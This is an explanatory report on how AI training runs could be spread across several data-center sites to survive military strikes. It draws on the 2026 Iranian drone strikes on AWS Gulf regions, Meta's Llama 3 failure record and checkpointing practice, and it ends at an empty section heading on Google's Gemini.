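# Training AI models across several sites as protection against strikes on data centers

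## How a model is trained and what a strike would destroy

Companies train the largest AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips designed for AI calculations, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce one model. The chips in a run have to exchange results every few seconds, so developers have preferred to keep them in one place. Some now divide the work among several data centers, mainly because they can't get enough electricity at a single site. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* (Shilov, 2026) reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing the biggest clusters across regions. A project with chips in many distant places might also survive an attack that would stop a project with all its chips in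 one place.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatens to give the rival a decisive advantage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They describe an escalation from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers, which they think are probably unnecessary. They doubt that fortification would help, because they think nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build. They advise building in remote places to protect cities, but a remote campus is still a single target. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, add that data centers are large, immobile, expensive and dependent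 on local power and water, and that companies are now planning single campuses of up to eleven gigawatts. Whether spreading a project across several sites could protect it depends on how training works.

### One training step

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, divides training on a single chip into three steps. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one), then measures how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, it computes the gradient, which indicates which way to change each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Finally, the chip uses the gradient to update the parameters before taking the next batch.

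The most common way to share training among many chips is data parallelism. Suppose four groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model. Each group computes a gradient from a quarter of the batch. The groups then exchange gradients, average them and apply the same update, so all four copies remain identical. Narayanan explains in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters* that the gradients are combined at the end of every iteration. This training is synchronous, meaning no group can begin the next step until all have finished the current one. If one group is lost, the other three wait indefinitely for its gradient unless the software can drop the missing group and continue.

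A large run repeats the step many times. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the research group Epoch AI calculated that a hypothetical 100-day run with batches of 1.1 billion tokens would make about 1.8 million updates, or roughly one every five seconds.

### Dividing the model itself

Data parallelism alone is not enough, because a large model does not fit on one chip. The chip must store each parameter along with running averages that the update rule uses, known as the optimizer state. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, part of *How To Scale Your Model* by Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, puts the total at ten bytes per parameter for a common update rule. At that rate, a TPU with 96 gigabytes of memory can hold at most about 9 billion parameters. A model of 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3, would need about 4 terabytes,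 or the memory of more than 42 such chips, before counting the data being processed. Developers therefore have to split each copy of the model as well as the batch.

Tensor parallelism splits single layers across several chips. Each chip computes part of the same multiplication, and the chips must exchange their intermediate results (activations) before and after each block of the model, with no further computation possible until the exchange is complete. Data parallelism exchanges gradients, and a chip can send those of one layer while it is still computing those of another. Tensor parallelism also moves more data when batches are large. In Austin and colleagues' simplified model, it moves 8BD bytes per layer in each step, compared with 8DF for data parallelism, where B is the number of tokens in the batch, D the width of the layer's input and F its inner width. Tensor parallelism therefore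 moves B/F times as much data. For Llama 2 13B, a small model with an inner width of 13,824, and a batch of 16 million tokens, that is more than 1,100 times as much. The very fast links between neighboring chips can handle this traffic, but links between cities are far too slow.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers. Each group passes its activations to the next, and during the backward pass the traffic goes the other way. Groups can stand idle while they wait for their turn, but only neighbors in the line communicate, so *GeoPipe* (2025) favors pipelines between distant sites. In simulations of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 in *CrossPipe* (2025), a pipeline between data centers ran up to 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism when the link carried only 4 gigabytes per second. The advantage shrank as the link grew and was negligible beyond 1,024 gigabytes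 per second. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), data parallelism generally does better where delay is the constraint, because it communicates only twice per batch, and the other two methods do better where link capacity is the constraint.

Data parallelism is the simplest of the training methods that can work across long distances. Austin and colleagues describe it as the typical choice for joining separate pods (blocks of up to 8,960 TPUs, each with its own fast network), with the model split only inside each pod. Data parallelism between sites also gives every site a whole model, which matters more under attack than in ordinary operation. If a pipeline runs through two sites, each holds half of the layers, and if one is lost, the other site cannot continue training until it has loaded the missing layers from a saved copy. A pipeline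 across many sites would increase the number of places where one strike could halt the run.

### Bandwidth and latency

How well distant sites can work together depends on the bandwidth and latency of the link between them. Bandwidth is how much data the link can carry per second. Latency is how long a signal takes to cross it, about 5 microseconds per kilometer in ordinary optical fiber.

Suppose two sites 1,000 kilometers apart exchange gradients for a model with 405 billion parameters, at 16 bits per gradient. A signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel between them. The gradients total about 6.5 trillion bits, so sending them over a link of one terabit (a trillion bits) per second takes about 6.5 seconds. Halving the distance would save 2.5 milliseconds, while doubling the bandwidth would save more than three seconds.

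With data parallelism, distance slows training very little if the owner can pay for enough fiber. Epoch AI did the calculation for a much larger case, a 72-trillion-parameter model trained at 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Latency around the whole network would be 24 milliseconds. With links of 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, one exchange of gradients would take about 220 milliseconds, under 5 percent of a five-second step. The network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because long links add points of failure and make the engineering harder. Cloud providers' scheduling software also usually confines a training job to one region to avoid traffic over slow long-distance links, according to *Bandwidth-Aware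 and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026).

### Work other than pretraining

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Pretraining is the hardest part of an AI project to spread across sites, but it is only one part. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of companies' research and development spending on computing went to the final runs behind released models. The share was 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The estimates have wide margins of error, and they measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently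 than final runs do, so the final runs' share of computation was probably higher.

Much of this other work is easy to divide among sites. Experiments are often small enough to run at a single site. Synthetic data is text generated by existing models to train later ones, and each machine can generate it without waiting for the others.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through scores on its own answers, lies somewhere in between. The loop in *DORA* (2026) has three parts: the model generates answers, the system prepares rewards for them, and the trainer updates the parameters. Generation accounts for much of the cost, and it can happen far from the trainer because the generating machines need only a fairly recent copy of the weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a decentralized run in which these machines used weights two or more steps old. The team first ran smaller experiments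 to check that the delay did not hurt the model.

Sending out new weights is still a burden on slow networks. *AuroraRL* (2026) puts the time for a model of only 8 billion parameters at over 100 seconds on ordinary long-distance connections. It reduces the load by sending only the changes, since each update affects few of the parameters. A dedicated link would also work. At 16 bits per parameter, the full weights total 128 gigabits, which would take under two seconds to send at 80 gigabits per second. A strike on one group of generating machines would slow such a system down, while a strike on the trainer would stop it. Copies of the weights would survive on the generating machines, but the optimizer state might be lost.

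*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported that the leading laboratories were concentrating on scaling up computing for reinforcement learning, though pretraining was still improving. Some developers already distribute their workloads widely. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to four families of chips across several cloud providers, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). This makes the company less dependent on any one supplier, but it does not necessarily mean that a single pretraining run could move between suppliers in an emergency.

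### What a strike takes away

An attack that disables a site can cost a project progress, time and computing capacity, and each of these losses has a different remedy.

A strike would destroy the training progress made since the last surviving checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything needed to resume the run, and one stored in the same building as the chips may be destroyed with them. Keeping copies elsewhere is cheap by the standards of these projects, and the 4 terabytes in the example above would cross a one-terabit-per-second link in about 32 seconds.

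Restarting training after a strike takes time, even with an intact checkpoint. Engineers have to determine what still works, find chips for the run, load the saved state, redivide the batches and check that the model is learning as before. Elastic training, which can drop a failed group of chips and continue with the rest, could remove most of this delay, but only if another site holds a complete copy of the model.

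Lost capacity is the computing power that the project can't use until it repairs or replaces what it lost, including undamaged chips that have no electricity or cooling. Neither checkpoints nor a training method that needs little communication would reduce this loss. If a strike destroyed a project's only site, a perfect copy of the model on another continent would preserve almost all of its progress, but the project would have no chips to train on. If it had four equal sites and lost one, it would keep three quarters of its chips.

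The developer might also cover part of the shortfall with chips from its other work. If final runs take a minority of its computing, it can suspend experiments and give their chips to the interrupted run. This would slow research on the next model, and the chips must have links good enough for pretraining. Denain and Wu estimated annual shares, which don't show how much computing could be freed at a given moment, since a final run may occupy a large part of the best hardware while it lasts.

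### Several buildings or several sites

A model reported as trained "across multiple data centers" may have been trained on a single campus, because each building there can count as a data center. Epoch AI suspects that the chips used to train Google's Gemini 2.5 were in two to four neighboring buildings, possibly all on one campus. It also mentions a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Only the distance in Nvidia's test would offer much protection from an attack.

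Separate buildings help against a fire or a cooling failure in one hall, but much less against a deliberate attack, which could hit them all together or cut off their shared power. The relevant unit is therefore the site, meaning one campus whose buildings are close enough together for one attack to disable them all. Even the number of sites can overstate how well a project is protected. If a training run has 90 percent of its chips on one campus and the rest on nine small ones, it has ten sites, but one strike could still remove 90 percent of its capacity.

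## Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, 2026

In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one was in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they were probably the first data centers that any country had deliberately attacked from the air. The United States and Israel had started bombing Iran at the end of February, and Iran was retaliating against Gulf states that host American bases. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain facility was targeted deliberately because of its supposed role in military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian statement.

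These were ordinary cloud facilities, which rent servers and storage to banks, shops and government departments. Iran was not trying to stop a training run. The case is useful mainly because AWS (2026) kept a public log of what failed, in what order, and how long it expected repairs to take.

### Regions and availability zones

AWS groups its data centers into 39 regions worldwide, each with at least three availability zones. A zone consists of one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. The zones of a region all lie within 100 kilometers of each other (Chan, *Iran's revenge*, 2026). They are far enough apart that a fire in one should not reach the next, and close enough that a signal travels between them in half a millisecond or less. Zones count as separate sites because a single drone could not disable two of them.

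The arrangement protects customers as long as the zones fail independently. If each of three zones has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being down on any given day, the chance that at least two are down on the same day is about three in a million, or once in roughly 900 years. A company that runs its application in all three could reasonably ignore that risk.

The assumption that zones fail independently roughly holds for burst pipes and faulty transformers, but not for air strikes, because an attacker who has hit one zone has the weapons and the motive to hit another. After a strike on one zone, the chance of losing a second may be closer to one in two than one in a thousand.

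### From the first strike to the November status

On the afternoon of March 1, what AWS at first called "objects" struck a data center in one of the three UAE zones and started a fire. AWS expected to need several hours to restore power and connectivity. The other two zones kept running, and customers who had spread their applications across zones were largely unaffected, although some network management functions returned errors.

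About 17 hours later, a second UAE zone and a zone in Bahrain lost power. AWS first logged the two failures on March 2, three minutes apart, but Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* dates all three strikes to March 1. On March 2, AWS also raised its estimate to at least a day and confirmed that drones had caused the damage.

On March 23 Amazon confirmed that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region again (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). By April 3, Kantrowitz (2026) had seen an internal Amazon memo that described zones in Dubai and Bahrain as "hard down" and likely to stay unavailable for an extended period. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. On April 30 AWS wrote that restoring normal operations in the two regions would take several months.

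In its next public update, on September 15, AWS said it could not restore access to anything that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region, or only in the UAE zone that the drones had hit first. It was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones. One of them had been working normally on March 2, but AWS now listed it as affected without explaining why. AWS said it was replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and would give an update there "in the coming months." It promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, its status page still marked both regions as disrupted.

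AWS has not said that it will abandon either country, but its estimate of the recovery time grew from hours to a day to several months, and then it stopped giving one. AWS first assumed that the main problem was a power cut. It made its later estimates after engineers had inspected the buildings and after further strikes, so the final delay reflects new damage as well as slow repairs.

### How the damage spread

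In the first UAE zone, the fire department shut off the power, including the backup generators, while it fought the fire. AWS then had to wait for permission to switch the electricity back on. Elsewhere, the strikes damaged the buildings' structure and power equipment, and the water used to fight the fires ruined more hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* also reports shock waves and mechanical failures in the cooling systems. The first Bahrain facility went down because a drone exploded nearby.

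Even undamaged servers could not run until engineers had restored their power and cooling. AWS also had to coordinate with local authorities and confirm that its staff could work safely. Undamaged accelerators at a training site would be unusable for the same reasons.

The strikes also disrupted service in the UAE zone that no drone had hit. After the second UAE zone failed, customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region, though existing servers in the third zone kept running. The web console and command-line tools that customers use to control their systems also broke down. Some AWS services in the intact zone depended on others in the damaged ones. A developer with several training sites could have a similar weakness if only one site held the job scheduler, the training data or the system for authorizing users.

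### Why three zones were not enough

AWS designed S3, its main storage service, to survive the complete loss of one zone, and for 17 hours it did. When the second zone went down, customers began to see high failure rates when storing and retrieving data. Engineers changed the software to work with what was left. By March 3 customers could save new files and read them back, but full access to older files still depended on repairing the buildings, according to AWS.

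*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the collapse to the simultaneous loss of several zones, which broke the standard recovery plans. The strikes happened at different times. The two UAE zones failed 17 hours apart and the two Bahrain zones about a month apart, but in each country the outages overlapped because the second zone failed before AWS had repaired the first.

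An attacker doesn't have to hit every site used for training in one night. If a damaged site takes most of a year to replace, the damage from strikes spread over several months will accumulate, and a project that could continue after the first strike may not be able to after the third. Spreading out does give the owner time between strikes to move work, strengthen air defenses or negotiate, and in Bahrain most customers used the month between strikes to leave.

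The AWS regions in the UAE and Bahrain are in different countries, several hundred kilometers apart, but both were disrupted on the same morning. A company that had used one as the backup for the other would have gained little from it. The AWS regions in Europe, Asia and the United States remained available, but they were outside the war. In a war between two powers that can strike across oceans, it would be harder to find a site that was clearly out of reach.

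### Customers with copies elsewhere

The first failures interrupted services across the Gulf. Christian lists those affected as three large UAE banks, the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company based in Dubai. Careem moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. Most customers in both countries eventually made similar moves, using backups stored abroad or copying out whatever data they could still reach.

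Some customers could not legally move to the nearest working region, because government agencies, banks and healthcare providers are often required to keep data inside the country. Others hadn't moved in time. MongoDB, which runs databases on AWS, told customers in its notice *Impaired Cluster Operations* after the April 30 update that it had no way to recover data held only in Bahrain. Databases there could no longer migrate or restore from a backup. AWS confirmed in September that the loss was permanent, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026).

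For a training run, the equivalent precaution is to keep recent checkpoints off-site. Copying has to be automatic and frequent, since a developer can't count on having a month between the first warning and the final loss. National security rules could hinder this, much as data residency rules did in the Gulf. If a government forbade the weights of a secret model to leave one guarded campus, the rule would protect them from theft, but a strike on that campus could destroy every copy.

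Besides its copies, Careem needed servers to run on, and AWS had enough spare ones in other regions. But after the loss of the first UAE zone, AWS warned of longer waits for some types of machine because so many customers were moving to the other two. Most cloud customers are small, so they can use spare capacity scattered around the world. A large training run would need a single, very large block of well-connected accelerators, and few companies would have that many idle. In *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, complained that computing capacity was already scarce.

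### The Daejeon fire

Five months before the Gulf strikes, South Korea lost government data in a similar way, though without an attack. On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data center hosting systems for much of the national government. The fire hit 96 systems directly, and staff shut down 551 others to protect them from overheating. The government later put the total number of affected systems at 709.

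Many services came back within days or weeks, but restoring all of them took about three months. The government moved some of the systems to another of its centers, in Daegu. It could not recover the G-Drive, a shared storage service that held 858 terabytes of civil servants' working files and had no outside copy. Officials said the service was too large to back up. Training checkpoints are small enough to back up. A 4-terabyte checkpoint of Meta's largest Llama 3 would be less than half a percent of the size of the G-Drive.

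Three months is much shorter than the delay in the Gulf, but the South Korean figure mostly measures how long it took to restart surviving machines and move services to other hardware. The fire also happened in peacetime, so nobody was likely to attack the building, and repair crews could start as soon as it was safe to enter.

### Applying the recovery times to AI training

Eight months or more may be too long an estimate of the time needed to recover from a strike on a training site, because Amazon could afford to wait. It waived all usage charges in the two regions for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*. Haranas puts its planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion. Customers who moved to Europe or Asia could also keep paying Amazon there,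 which made the repairs less urgent.

The company also had good reason to hold back. Tom's Hardware noted in the spring that the truce between the United States and Iran was uneasy and expensive new equipment might be destroyed as soon as it was installed. A government that considered its AI project vital to national survival might accept that risk or put air defenses around the site, and it could order suppliers to serve the project first. Amazon could not deploy air defenses or give suppliers such orders, and it may not have wanted to rush.

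Other differences suggest a longer delay. The attacks did not level the Gulf buildings, and a heavier attack by a major power might leave nothing to repair. A frontier training campus also needs far more power and cooling in one place than an ordinary cloud facility, and its owner would have to buy large amounts of specialized equipment, some of it with long lead times. Tom's Hardware suggested that the chip shortage might slow even Amazon's repairs. AWS has not disclosed how many servers it lost or how much of each building was beyond repair, so outsiders cannot calculate a rebuilding rate and apply it to a larger site.

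The Gulf figures are better evidence of the order of recovery. Customers with a copy and somewhere to run it were working again in as little as one night. Software changes restored part of the storage service within two days of the second UAE failure, but the buildings were still out of service in November. An AI developer that lost one of several sites might likewise resume its training run elsewhere long before the lost capacity returned, if the remaining sites had enough chips.

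The UAE may protect its data centers rather than spread them out. By September it was considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If underground construction is as slow as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, they would be finished too late to replace what AWS lost in 2026.

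## Meta's Llama 3 run and the progress lost between saved copies

Some AWS customers in the Gulf permanently lost data because they had no copy outside the damaged region. Developers of large models constantly save copies of their work because, even in peacetime, something breaks every few hours in a cluster of tens of thousands of chips. Those copies would limit the loss from a strike only if some were stored outside the site.

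### The failure record

Meta published the most thorough record of such breakdowns in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The company trained its 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, all in one data center building. During 54 days of pretraining, the job stopped 466 times. Meta planned 47 of the stops, mostly to upgrade firmware or change the settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected and came every 3.1 hours on average.

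Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty GPUs caused 148 stops, and the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. Software bugs accounted for 54, network switches and cables for 35, and power supplies for three. The list includes no fire or power cut that disabled the building.

The training was synchronous, so one broken GPU could force the other 16,383 to restart from the last checkpoint. Even so, Meta spent more than 90 percent of the elapsed time on useful training, a share engineers call effective training time or goodput. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

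### From 16,000 GPUs to 100,000

Meta's hardware has since become more reliable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a later job on about 32,000 GPUs. The equivalent rate for Llama 3 was 3.8, calculated at eight GPUs per server. The later job used the same basic method, stopping everything and restarting from a checkpoint, and achieved 95 to 97 percent effective training time.

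At 100,000 GPUs that method no longer worked well. Meta's engineers found that a failure occurred every 18 minutes, compared with about every 50 minutes at the rate seen in the 32,000-GPU job. Restarting also took longer, up to 10 minutes. Reconnecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, but reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds, and the first step after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. A 10-minute restart left 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44 percent.

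Meta's solution is fault-tolerant hybrid sharded data parallelism (FT-HSDP). Meta divides the cluster into 10 to 20 groups of GPUs, called replicas. Each replica holds a complete copy of the model, which is "sharded", or split into pieces, across its GPUs. When a GPU fails, only its replica has to restart. The others wait up to 60 seconds for the missing gradient, drop the failed replica, repeat the interrupted step if necessary and continue.

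Meanwhile, the failed replica gets a replacement GPU, restarts, and copies the current parameters and optimizer state from the memory of the healthy replicas while they compute their next step. It has no gradient to add when they finish, so it sends a gradient of zero. After the exchange, every replica applies the same update, and all of them hold the same model again.

Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,000 GPUs, in twelve replicas spread over four nearby buildings. Shutting down one replica stalled the run for about three minutes, and bringing it back stalled the run for another 100 seconds. They traced half of the first delay to two problems they have since solved, which should cut the total stall to about three minutes. For the other seven minutes of a ten-minute repair, eleven of the twelve replicas keep working. Effective training time over 18 minutes would then be (8 + 7 × 11/12)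 / 18, or 80 percent.

Dropping a replica also means training on less data in some steps, which could harm the model. In smaller experiments on 256 GPUs, the team removed up to three replicas at a time for up to 4,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more in the short run, but the final models were about as good as those from uninterrupted training. The team acknowledges that these results may not hold at 100,000 GPUs, though almost nobody could afford to repeat the comparison at that scale.

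FT-HSDP is a working example of elastic training, and it could also help against an attack. If each of the four buildings held three replicas, losing one building would leave nine complete copies of the current model in memory, and the run would lose at most the step in progress. But at full scale, the team tested the loss of only one replica. The buildings are also close together, so one attack might disable all of them.

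### What a checkpoint contains

*Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the storage systems behind model training at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. ByteDance's checkpoints contain the model's parameters, the optimizer state, the position in the training data, and metadata. Using the finished model requires only the parameters, which typically take up two bytes each.

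The optimizer state makes a checkpoint much larger. Adam, a widely used update rule, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, usually at four bytes each. Many systems also keep a four-byte version of the parameter, because an update is often too small to change a two-byte number. The total is 12 bytes per parameter, six times the two bytes used in the finished model. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same ratio for Adam's memory use.

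The earlier figure of ten bytes per parameter assumed two-byte parameters with no four-byte copy. Lockwood (2025) assumes 14 bytes in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* and suggests 16 elsewhere. At 12 bytes, a model with a trillion parameters has a 12-terabyte checkpoint, although the finished model would take up only 2 terabytes. Adding GPUs doesn't make the checkpoint much larger, because the replicas hold identical parameters and optimizer states and only one has to save them.

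A team that lost the optimizer state but still had the parameters could resume training and keep most of its progress. The run would not continue exactly as before, because the running averages would have to build up again. The team would probably use smaller updates at first to keep the model stable.

### How often to save

Every save may interrupt training, but saving less often means repeating more work after a failure. In 1974 Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, derived a simple rule for the best compromise. Let S be the time that training pauses for each save, M the mean time between failures, and T the interval between saves. Saving takes up a fraction S/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so repeated work takes up roughly T/(2M). The sum is smallest when the two costs are equal, which gives

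T = √(2 × S × M).

If a cluster of 16,000 GPUs fails once every three hours and pauses for one minute to save, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. The developer would then spend about 5 percent of the time saving and another 5 percent repeating lost work. Young's own example was an IBM 360/50 mainframe that failed about every 15 hours and took 15 seconds to save. Its best interval was about 21 minutes, close to the GPU cluster's.

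The formula assumes that failures are random and that operators notice them immediately. Young admitted that real failures often come in bunches, because operators may wrongly believe they have fixed the underlying fault. *Leto* (2026) still uses the formula to set save intervals when comparing recovery systems.

Only the pause in training counts toward S. As *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) explains, a large system may need several minutes to finish a save in the background but stop computing for only a few seconds. If the pause in the example above were five seconds instead of a minute, the best interval would fall to about five and a half minutes, and the combined loss to 3 percent.

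Intervals between saves vary widely in practice. The developers of Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, derived a formula equivalent to Young's and saved every 48 minutes, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). OpenAI saves "every several minutes," according to Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025). A much smaller run on 504 GPUs, described in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), saved every 2.2 hours during one phase, about three times the interval Young's formula recommends. Its failures each erased an average of 0.98 hours of training, a little less than half the interval.

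Larger clusters need shorter intervals between checkpoints. SNIA's *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (2026), a presentation from a storage industry group, projects 50 to 60 failures per day at 100,000 GPUs. It sets a target of one checkpoint every 30 to 40 seconds to keep goodput at 97.5 percent.

### Memory, local disks and remote storage

Developers can save this often because they keep most copies on or near the servers that made them. Saving is fastest when the checkpoint goes to the ordinary memory of the same server or its neighbors. *Gemini* (2023), a research system unrelated to Google's model of that name, saved to memory at every step without slowing training. Local solid-state disks are slower but keep their contents when the power goes off. Remote storage, a separate system that the servers reach over a network, is slower still, but it survives the loss of the servers.

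In *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing*, Messer and Kakurin (2025) explain how Google Cloud combines these options for its customers. Each server saves to its own memory, and the software copies the data to other servers in the cluster. Where possible, it chooses one nearby server, which is fast to reach but more likely to fail at the same time as the original, and one in a different block of machines. It also makes regular backups to Google's Cloud Storage. After a failure, the job uses the most recent complete copy it can find. Customers could previously save only every 30 minutes and might wait another 30 for a checkpoint to load. With copies in memory, they can restore a job on thousands of servers in under a minute.

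Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance saves training progress to host memory and local disks at every step, which takes less than 0.9 percent of training time. The company spreads the backups across machines so that the failure of one group would not destroy both the original and its copy. One of its jobs ran on 9,600 GPUs for three months with 97 percent effective training time.

Copies reach remote storage much less often. Lockwood, who works for the storage company VAST Data, analyzed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs on its customers' systems. In a run with about 800 billion parameters, a new checkpoint arrived in shared storage every 40 minutes and took 3.6 minutes to write. Lockwood infers that developers save more often to local disks and use shared storage mainly in case a whole server fails along with its disks. Lockwood attributes about 5 percent of the failures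 in Meta's Llama run to this kind of failure.

Other companies' intervals are similar. Meta's 100,000-GPU system saves a copy to remote storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes, and needs those copies only if the entire job has to restart. Step times in the ByteDance jobs that Chen and colleagues studied imply intervals of 28 minutes to almost two hours.

"Remote" storage may still be on the same campus. *TierCheck* (2026) uses it to protect against the failure of whole racks (cabinets of servers), a much smaller loss than a building. Meta trained Llama directly on Tectonic, a storage layer that operates within a single region, although another layer above it is global (Meta, 2026). Cloud customers can choose storage that keeps copies in several availability zones. In Azure's version, the zones are all in the same region, according to Microsoft, and the strikes in the Gulf disabled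 several zones of one region.

### The newest copy off-site

If a strike destroyed all the storage at a site, the progress lost would depend on the age of the newest complete checkpoint stored elsewhere.

Sending the 12-terabyte (96,000-gigabit) checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model to another site over a link of 100 gigabits per second would take 16 minutes. If the developer sends a new checkpoint as soon as the previous one has arrived, the newest complete copy is 16 minutes old on arrival and 32 minutes old just before the next one arrives. With one copy per hour, the age would range from 16 to 76 minutes. A partial copy would usually be of little use, so if a strike interrupted a transfer, the developer would have to resume from the previous copy.

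A faster link would shorten these times, and 100 gigabits per second is modest by the standards of AI companies. At one terabit per second, the same checkpoint would take 96 seconds. Training can continue during the off-site transfer because the software can read the data from local storage. The transfer mainly requires network capacity and disk space.

No frontier developer appears to have published how often it copies full checkpoints to another site. OpenAI had the means to make such copies. *Supercharging OpenAI Training with Azure Blob Storage* (Vallery and Devaraju, 2024) presented Microsoft's ability to copy data between regions at several terabits per second. Microsoft's 2025 account describes OpenAI using Azure tools to move data between regions, mainly to use GPUs wherever they were available. Neither source gives a schedule for off-site checkpoints, though OpenAI may have had an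 unpublished one.

The best public evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who describe regular transfers of checkpoints between data centers at ByteDance. The company tests each model during training because a model can get worse at useful tasks without any sign of it in the training loss. The tests often run on older chips in other data centers, and a new one typically starts every 1,000 steps, or every 2.3 to 5.3 hours at the step times of the jobs in the study.

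These transfers would leave another site with a fairly recent version of the model but not a full checkpoint, because the testing system only needs to run the model and so discards the optimizer state. The link between data centers can carry 60 gigabits per second, but about 200 tasks share it at any one time, and a single task often gets less than one gigabyte per second. Fetching and merging the parameters of one large multimodal model took about two hours, until the engineers cut the delay by 71 percent by sending them in larger blocks ahead of time. A full 12-terabyte checkpoint would take more than three hours to transfer at one gigabyte per second.

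ByteDance set up these transfers to catch faulty models, and the protection they offer against an attack is incidental. If the company found room for the tests at the training site, it would no longer need to send the parameters elsewhere. A developer that wanted protection from strikes would have to require off-site copying regardless of where it ran its tests, and check periodically that it could resume a run from the copies.

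### Lost progress and lost hardware

Developers have to save checkpoints often because of routine failures, but they don't need distant storage to recover from most of them. Most failures affect a single machine, and the best place to recover from those is a neighboring machine's memory. As this kind of recovery improves, developers have less everyday reason to keep a recent copy far away. A project that saves checkpoints frequently could therefore still lose its progress in a strike.

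Adequate off-site copies would still take little training time. Suppose a developer expected one strike per year and, unusually, had to pause training for a full minute for every off-site copy. Under Young's formula, the best interval between copies would be about 17 hours, and a strike would destroy eight or nine hours of work on average, plus whatever the run had done during the transfer. The formula gives all lost time equal weight, but a government in a race with a rival might choose to make copies more often. It could make them at least hourly if they were transferred in the background.

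Restarting would add some time. In one of the ByteDance jobs, an ordinary restart took 751 seconds, including five minutes to download the checkpoint, but that job had a working cluster and used the same storage. Moving to another site after an attack could take much longer, especially if the remaining chips differed in type or number. If the run's groups of chips didn't share a clock, saving a consistent snapshot would also be more complicated.

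Even so, losing a few hours or a day of progress would be minor compared with losing the hardware, if repairs took as long as they have in the Gulf. Reducing the age of the newest off-site checkpoint from five hours to 30 minutes would save only four and a half hours of computation.

The exception is a project with no usable copy outside the site. If a strike at the end of the 54 days had destroyed Meta's cluster and every checkpoint, the company would have had to replace the GPUs and repeat at least 54 days of training. A developer can avoid repeating all that training by keeping checkpoints at another site, which requires a network link and a few dozen terabytes of storage.

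A run that used data parallelism across distant sites, with the full parameters and optimizer state at each, would lose even less progress in a strike, because the surviving sites would have a copy no more than about one training step old.

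## Google's Gemini runs across several data centers

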